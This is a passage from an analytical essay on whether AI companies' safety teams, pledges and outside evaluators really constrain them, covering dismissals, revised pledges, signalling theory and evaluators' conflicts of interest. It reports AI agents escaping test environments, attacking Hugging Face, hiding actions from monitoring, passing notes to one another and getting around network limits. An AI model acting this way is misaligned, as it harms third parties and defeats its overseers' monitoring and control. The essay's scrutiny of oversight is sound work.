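So the group passes the test, though barely on one count. But the test requires little, since any degree of power is enough to pass, including the power to make recommendations that the leadership usually follows but may reject. The scholars who adapted the test for ethics offices acknowledge that an office can have real power and still leave a company open to the charge of ethics washing, for instance if the office is too small for its task or applies its principles only when there is no deadline.

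OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026 looks like an example of a safety office that is too small. The company says it had concentrated on the activities it thought riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later found a flaw through which agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

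On this theory, an ethics office also needs outside pressure that it helps the company deal with. The pressure may come from the public, government or people the company needs to keep, such as investors and skilled workers. Under premise 1, AI companies need acceptance from much the same people. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A company can easily overrule a safety team of a few dozen, but this is much harder if several hundred engineers in other departments agree with the team.

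### What ethics staff told interviewers

*Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, draws on interviews with "ethics owners", people in Silicon Valley whose job was to look after ethics. They found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that technology companies employ the best people, who can therefore work out ethics for themselves; that the remedy for a problem with technology is more technology; and that a company can do only what its market will bear. Ethics owners could get procedures adopted if they accepted these beliefs, but had nobody to appeal to if they challenged them, for example by arguing that the company should leave a profitable market.

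*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with technology workers who were trying to bring AI ethics into product development. Besides the pressure of product launches, they described being judged on numerical targets, when ethical improvements are hard to quantify. They also said managers reorganised teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the colleagues who knew and trusted them. In Hickson's terms, each reorganisation made the ethics staff less central again. Raising a problem became a personal risk, and interviewees from marginalised backgrounds felt that risk most.

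Both studies support premise 3, but neither can show how often ethics staff changed a product. People who feel thwarted may be more willing to talk to researchers, and those who won an argument may be barred from discussing it. Both studies also concern ethics staff in technology companies generally. Engineers who test whether a model can build weapons produce measurable results, so they may not have the same difficulty putting numbers on their work.

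### Safety research that also pays

A safety team needs no power over its company to do some kinds of research, because the company would want that research anyway. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and considered what a company stood to gain from each in reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness.

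The largest group, 31 papers, concerned better ways of training models on human judgements. Researchers first developed that technique for safety, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult a customer. Another 19 papers concerned interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Only two papers covered building systems that are safe by design, one covered creating small models that misbehave so that researchers can study them, and none covered the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to continue to have little incentive to work on these three subjects.

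That list seems to have anticipated the 2026 incidents. Thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, adds that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months. The danger came from many systems acting together, and the three companies had published no safety papers on that subject in the period.

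Delaney and colleagues counted only published papers, and a company may keep its work secret to avoid helping attackers or competitors. They also left out the values of the people who run the companies, because they couldn't tell how these would affect the choice of research. But a neglected subject can become urgent quickly. Their review found no papers on controlling models that might be working against their developers. Two years later, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring, prompted by an attack on another company, took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

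Companies also have to switch on the safeguards they develop. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that companies often run their newest models internally without the protections they apply to public versions. Gioino notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged such gaps. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models were running without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests. There is an innocent reason to turn off refusals, since nobody can measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try, but that doesn't explain turning off the monitoring.

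### Dismissals at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she left the company in December 2020. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. Managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

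Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored relevant research and hadn't met the company's standard for publication. Many of Gebru's colleagues thought this was a pretext. The opening essay of *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2021) placed the case in a long history of institutions discrediting Black women. Two months after Gebru left, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

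Google failed to suppress the paper, which drew far more readers because of the dispute. But the case is good evidence of how much freedom in-house researchers have. Google let Gebru's team study bias in its products for years, but the team lost its leaders after a paper questioned the direction of the whole business. This is roughly the limit Bietti would expect.

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public on 1 October 2026, was similar. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

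The three tell it differently, and their cases are not alike:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says that OpenAI told him, orally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on a joint commitment to keep models monitorable, so that people can follow their reasoning and catch misbehaviour. In the letter he and the others say that senior people at OpenAI knew of this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
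- **Wang** says that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. She had been given it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking a story about Astra to the press, and they point out that the story damaged their own work. They don't claim that every rule was clear, and they write that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making its policies as it went along.

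Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same information or violating its staff's privacy, and a company that trains dangerous models has good reason to be strict about secrets. The three have an interest in having their version believed. But one of their complaints is valid whichever account is true. If staff don't know which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired, cautious employees will have fewer of those conversations. OpenAI could have reduced that effect by publishing rules for such contacts, as the three asked, without discussing the dismissals.

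### Two pledges that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

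OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it held in mid-2023. It then bought much more, so the promised amount became a steadily smaller share of its total. The promise was unusually concrete, but OpenAI never published figures that would let anyone check whether it was kept. The public only learned that the promise had not been met because people who knew disclosed it.

Anthropic rewrote its most important pledge rather than breaking it. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, the company promised to pause training more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind what their capabilities required. Except in an extreme emergency, the promise did not depend on what competitors did. A 2024 revision allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had reached the same level of danger without equivalent protections.

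The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and much of the old promise is now in the industry part. *Time* reported that the company would now consider delaying development if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more, including regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan with safety goals that outsiders can grade. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on.

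Kaplan's argument may be correct. If one careful company stops and three careless ones don't, the world may be no safer. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise and gained credit for it. People who trusted the company because it had committed to stop were relying on a commitment it could withdraw by publishing a new document. The old policy did have effects while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But the policy never led to a pause, at least not publicly.

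### Why cost matters as evidence

A pledge is informative only to the extent that a company that didn't mean it would have behaved differently. The economist Michael Spence worked out the general idea in 1973 with the example of job applicants. Employers can't see ability directly, so they look at education. In his model, education is informative because it is harder for less able people, who therefore don't find it worth the trouble. A signal separates the two groups if the benefit of being believed outweighs the burden of sending it for people who have the quality, but not for those who lack it.

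The strength of an action as evidence that a company is serious about safety is the probability that a serious company would take it divided by the probability that an unserious one would. Suppose 90% of serious companies would publish a safety pledge, and 80% of unserious ones would too. Seeing the pledge then multiplies the odds that a company is serious by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If half of serious companies would hold back a major training run over a doubtful test result, but only a tenth of unserious ones would, seeing a company do so multiplies the odds by five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a long list of pledges may be weaker evidence than one expensive decision.

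The political scientist James Fearon, writing about threats between states, distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A government can sink costs by spending resources it can't recover, such as by moving an army, or it can tie its hands, so that it will suffer later if it backs down. Safety pledges are attempts to tie hands, but they bind weakly because the company that made the pledge can usually amend it and the only penalty is some bad press. A pause in training sinks costs, because the company can't recover the lost weeks even if it changes its policy the next day, but the pause doesn't constrain what the company does afterward.

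Companies can also make sacrifices for reasons other than safety. A company that isn't serious about safety might pause because its lawyers insisted, so how strongly a sacrifice indicates seriousness depends on the other pressures the company faced at the time.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first paused training in late July 2026, after discovering its agents attacking Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

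The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes how an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach the system that translates web addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed the escape five days later and stopped running its most capable models. According to Reuters, before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found.

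The July pause is weak evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, because a company with no interest in ethics would also have paused in those circumstances. OpenAI's agents had done things to another company that would be crimes if people had done them, and that company could sue. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Kahn reports that these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia and exposed private images from ChatGPT's users.

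The September pause is more interesting because the agent seems to have done little harm. A company that didn't take safety seriously might have fixed the fault quietly and carried on. But the pause was short, and by then the press and several governments were watching, Altman had just promised to let in outside evaluators, and a third incident would have been very damaging.

The best evidence that safety teams and pledges constrain companies is that OpenAI slowed Astra in August, though Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own staff ran preliminary tests, got a result they couldn't dismiss, and applied a rule the company had written before it knew which model would trigger it. Some of the research on Astra was still suspended eleven days later. This comes close to what a critic should accept as a constraint, but OpenAI made the decision less than three weeks after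 the attack became public, so nobody can say whether it would have followed the rule if there had been no attack.

Even so, an agent got around OpenAI's stricter controls within five weeks of their announcement on 18 August. A company can accept a real constraint on its business and still fail to constrain its models, and people who hear about a pause may not distinguish between the two.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

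Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei wrote in late February that the company could not agree in good conscience. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

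Refusing cost Anthropic more than advertising its principles would have, and the company knew of the threats before it refused. Still, it stood to gain, because it competes for researchers and customers who care about its reputation for caution. Its chatbot rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. Amodei also argued that present models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, a practical reason that any manufacturer might give. But the chatbot's popularity was hard to foresee, and the loss of the government as a customer was certain and immediate, so commercial motives alone don't explain the refusal well.

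The episode's bearing on safety teams is less clear, because the chief executive made the decision and it concerned what a customer might do with a finished product. In the same week that Anthropic held to a limit on a customer at considerable expense, it rewrote its scaling policy and loosened a limit on its own training. A critic who thinks companies give way where their core business is at stake can point to both decisions.

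### Scores for kept pledges

Individual cases can be chosen to suit an argument. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tried to assess companies systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had signed eight commitments that the Biden administration negotiated from 2023 onwards, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers developed a detailed rubric from these commitments and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

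The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

Because the scores depend on disclosure, a zero may mean that a company protects its model weights badly or that it says nothing about how it protects them. The researchers regard the silence as a fault in itself, because a commitment that nobody can check gives the public no reason for confidence. OpenAI scored highest, but it left its Superalignment pledge unmet. That pledge was not among the eight commitments scored, so a high score does not show that a company keeps its other promises.

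The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than pledges. The institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training, is critical of the industry, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. For the December 2025 edition, the panel assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or worse. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

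The grades separate companies with large safety teams from those without, which counts a little against the view that such teams are only for show. They also suggest that the leaders fall well short of what they say the technology requires. But nothing happens to a company that gets a D. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, says that even good outside testing becomes "a checkbox exercise" unless somebody can require the company to fix the problems testers find.

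## How independent the outside evaluators are

OpenAI employed Korbak, Wang and Balesni and could fire them, but it can't fire anyone at METR or Transluce, which is a good reason to give more weight to what those groups report about it. The AI companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, also sees this advantage, writing that outside assessments may "help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims". But a company can put pressure on evaluators in other ways, and an evaluator may be protected from some of these and not others.

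### Five channels of influence

An AI company can influence an outside evaluator through five channels:

- *Money.* The company pays the evaluator, gives it something it would otherwise have to buy, or has made its donors rich.
- *Staff.* The evaluator's people used to work for the company, hope to work for it, or need its approval to join the project.
- *Access.* The evaluator sees only what the company shows it, and could lose even that.
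- *Choice of questions.* The company decides what the evaluator investigates.
- *Control of publication.* The company can delay, cut or forbid the report.

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some respects but not others. Anthropic paid METR nothing for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it could remove any non-public information from the report. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, but it has mostly needed AI companies' consent to test their models. A campaign group with no inside access to an AI company is independent in all five respects, but it can't find out whether the company's monitoring works. An evaluator may have to give up some independence to learn anything the public doesn't already know.

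The channels also affect one another. If a report contains all its evidence, readers can check the reasoning and needn't care much who paid the author. The author's funding and job prospects matter much more if a company has removed the evidence, because readers then have only the author's judgement to rely on.

### The evaluators' letter and the AEF-1 standard

The letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026 set five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation:

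1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and they disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and offer no reward that depends on the findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
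4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the access that senior employees have when they carry out comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

These conditions still allow an AI company to pay an evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results. The letter has no specific rule about donors who own shares in AI companies or evaluators who used to work for one. Its general duty to disclose conflicts covers both.

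AEF-1, which the signatories cite as an example of what they want, has more detailed rules. The forum published this standard as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early users. Section 2.2 bars the company that provides the AI system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation, with a checklist of specific questions, including whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the provider or its direct competitors.

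### Bak-Coleman's objections

In his first post, in November 2026, Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity between them and their inspectors. He doubted that the charity would reassure anyone. People involved in the forum then sent him AEF-1. In his December reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. The standard is about 19 pages long, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. He also found no sign that it drew on the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

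**Past and future jobs.** The question about simultaneous employment misses anyone who left the company last month or is negotiating to join it next month. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment of Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
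- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His recent employment isn't in the report's checklist.
- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety document for the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, but the general rule in section 2.4 is broader. A possible job with the company under assessment is surely a "potential" conflict, so an evaluator who took the rule seriously would disclose it. METR did disclose the job talks, and its report is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The Cunningham case is better evidence for him, because if the checklist had asked about the previous four years, that job would have been listed without anyone having to decide whether it mattered.

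METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, goes further than AEF-1 in one respect. METR writes down every potential conflict in full and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test has no time limit and could cover friendships as well as jobs. But METR's own staff have to judge how that outsider would react, and they probably think better of their colleagues than a stranger would. A fixed period like the one at *PNAS* is cruder but harder to dispute.

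Journals' rules don't enforce themselves, either, as the social media study that Bak-Coleman co-wrote showed.

Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about personal relationships. In his hypothetical example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still runs it, and founds an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. She offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch any of this, and the general rule would do so only if he chose to apply it to himself.

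Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator can comply with AEF-1 while its donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Medical journals generally ask authors who funded a study, but not what shares the funder owns. They rarely need to, because anyone can guess what a drug company hopes a trial of its drug will find. But a reader who sees that a charitable foundation funded an evaluator can't tell from that whether the foundation has a stake in the results. The case for disclosing donors' investments is therefore stronger in AI evaluation than in medicine, even if most journals don't require it.

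**Future access.** An evaluator that wants to come back next year has a reason to be agreeable this year, even if it has no donors, shares or former company staff. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this incentive. There is little evidence that evaluators give way to it, though some groups reportedly feared signing a statement against Anthropic. Still, the conditions for it are easy to find. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't finalised. OpenAI will therefore know how Transluce handled the first assessment before deciding how much to show it in the second. The September letter's ban on retaliation would help an evaluator that a company sued, but it would do much less for one that the company simply didn't invite back.

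### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors before it chose them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas for assessment and seven principles on 22 September, four days after the evaluators' letter. One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish. Security researchers give software companies time to fix flaws for the same reason they keep those flaws private, which is to avoid helping attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a finding about the company's conduct, such as a safety rule its staff ignored. Delaying such a finding mostly lets the company announce the remedy along with the fault.

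The November agreements differ in what each group will study and see. Mowshowitz reproduces much of what OpenAI and the assessors announced, and Apollo Research and Transluce published their own accounts.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, some staff | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the facts independently |
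| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers that one run |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
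| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by examining models' internals | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. It sets its own priorities and can change its searches as it learns more, within the run that OpenAI selected and agreed limits on access and resources. OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards during training and internal use as the subject of the whole first phase. The September letter had asked companies to let evaluators examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well.

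Money is the least worrying way OpenAI could influence Transluce under their agreement. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends it devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs some check like this before outsiders handle its unreleased models, but it could also use the check to keep out a known critic, so it matters whether evaluators can tell the public about a rejection.

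The evaluators' access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. According to NPR, Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought only two of the four groups could talk to employees at all. She valued these conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

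Korbak's dismissal had already given employees a reason to be cautious with outside evaluators, and this rule gives them another.

An **attestation** is a formal statement in which OpenAI confirms a fact. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that somebody turned off a monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay, since engineers can be wrong about what happened on another team. It also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish information that an outsider can get only by being in the building.

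OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the Transluce provision goes well beyond the short list of interests that a company could protect under the letter. Both evaluators can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

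Transluce's other restriction may harm the public more. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. If Apollo Research is right that some of the gravest risks arise during internal use, Transluce may be unable to publish its most important findings.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This comes close to the unfiltered contact with boards that the letter requested. The committee's independence is debatable, however. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, everyone on the foundation's eleven-person board except Christiano and the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sits on the company's board. These nine people have duties both to the foundation's charitable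 mission and to investors.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The agreements go further than OpenAI's earlier practice. In its answers to a 2025 questionnaire, printed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its model o3 and the candidates for its final release. The new assessors will also have access to training data, monitoring records and some of the people who do the work.

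### What Anthropic let METR publish

Anthropic's definition of a suitable evaluator resembles the letter's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture. Whether Accenture meets the letter's condition about other significant business depends on what else the two companies sell to each other.

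The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have changed quickly. For a review published on 20 October, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, under an agreement made before the new arrangement. Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it, but did neither. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that METR's staff changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

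METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out two weeks later. The terms were better because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

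Anthropic cut nothing from the review it could have suppressed entirely, but cut a great deal from the second team's review, over which it had less power. The most likely reason is that the second team had seen far more that Anthropic had reason to withhold. An evaluator with deeper access has more evidence but may be able to publish a smaller share of it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. Their time adds up to roughly six person-months. Apollo's project at OpenAI would come to 24 person-months if all six people worked on it full time, so OpenAI may get the larger inspection even though it gives narrower access.

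Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Much of the project took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so later reports will be a fairer test of that promise.

Readers of the assessment learn that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but they can't examine much of the evidence that persuaded METR. The safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about this in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could mark true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well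 on an alignment test simply because its training taught it to pass the test. Experts in such a young science disagree about what the same evidence means, and METR itself reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A financial auditor can keep a client's ledgers confidential because other accountants would mostly reach the same conclusions from them. METR can't yet say that other evaluators would mostly reach its conclusions from the same evidence. Until it can, the public has to rely on METR's judgement, which makes Bak-Coleman's questions about job talks and donors harder to dismiss.

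### Goodfire, an assessor with a stake on each side

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nineteen months later, Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor. Roughly between these events, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in *The Information* that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down.

AEF-1 might permit all of this. Section 2.2 bars control by the company under assessment, and Anthropic's minority investment in Goodfire doesn't give OpenAI control. If Anthropic still has its shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under section 2.4. Bak-Coleman objects that a competitor could control an evaluator outright without breaching section 2.2. He adds that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

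The September letter is stricter. It says AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, but doesn't specify whether a small shareholding counts as ownership. It also excludes evaluators that have other significant commercial business with AI companies, which could rule out a firm that sells tools for examining AI models.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology restrict medical guideline panel members who have ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion. These members can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations their ties affect. The equivalent for Goodfire would be to let its researchers look for faults in OpenAI's models and leave the public verdict to someone else.

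This is more or less what OpenAI has arranged, since Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. They can check its findings against the model, so they have little need for it to be independent, and they were evidently not deterred by Anthropic's money. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The problem is that OpenAI introduced all four groups together as ones that would "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards. Someone who reads only that will give Goodfire the same weight as METR and credit OpenAI with four independent assessors, when it has perhaps three and a skilled supplier.

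Anthropic's stake favours harsh findings and OpenAI's business favours mild ones. There is no reason to expect these interests to cancel out, and no outsider could tell which had more influence.

### From AI wealth to an evaluator's payroll

Redwood Research was one of the two groups OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, traces Redwood's money to a $36 million grant and to Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made their fortune from Facebook and have also invested in Anthropic. A group that investigated one AI company has therefore received money, through a foundation, from investors in another.

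Each link in this chain of funding is a weaker tie than a fee would be. OpenAI pays Redwood nothing by this route. Most of the fortune behind the foundation came from Facebook shares, so the foundation could keep making grants even if every AI company failed. Bak-Coleman expects the further defence that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. He answers that he objects to the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever any one donor has done.

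The evaluators' next round of funding may be more closely tied to the AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Most of the money would go to causes unrelated to AI, but even a small fraction would be a large sum for the evaluators, and it would shrink if the companies' share prices fell. Stan calls independent scrutiny of AI a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations.

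Employees of AI companies already fund one evaluator, Transluce, directly rather than through a foundation. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 unconditional donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees 6%. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, but it may accept them if it discloses them.

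An Anthropic engineer who donates to Transluce owns shares that would lose value if an evaluator found something terrible about the company, but she presumably donates because she wants someone to look. It isn't obvious which motive matters more, or whether Transluce's staff think about either. The competitor problem also applies here, since Transluce is assessing OpenAI and gets more than five times as much money from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's.

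Donors also connect AI companies to bodies further removed from them. In September 2026, the United Nations acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on its AI panel after *Byline Times* reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). The panel had assessed both companies. These ties show that an international body that doesn't need the companies' money can still draw its experts from circles that depend on the companies' investors, though they don't show that anyone softened a finding.

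### Government institutes

Public institutes are the obvious alternative for anyone worried about donors' influence. AI companies don't pay Britain's AI Security Institute or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and neither has a foundation donor whose shares could lose value if the institute published a damaging report.

The government institutes have had much less independence in getting access to models. They have mostly tested models by agreement, so a company could give them less time or an earlier version of a model, or stop cooperating. In its 2025 answers, which the Future of Life Institute published, OpenAI lists the two governments' institutes alongside METR, Apollo and a firm called Pattern Labs, and describes them all as an extra layer of validation. It reports their findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", and deciding what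 is relevant gives it some control over publication, even when the tester is a government.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* is blunter, calling government evaluations broken in its title. The same issue reported that the American institute was about to get a new director. Officials have superiors with their own interests. A government may buy AI companies' products, want them to invest in the country, or be angry with them. The US government was in court with Anthropic in 2026 over the company's limits on military use, and a harsh official report on Anthropic's models that spring would have invited suspicion of political motives.

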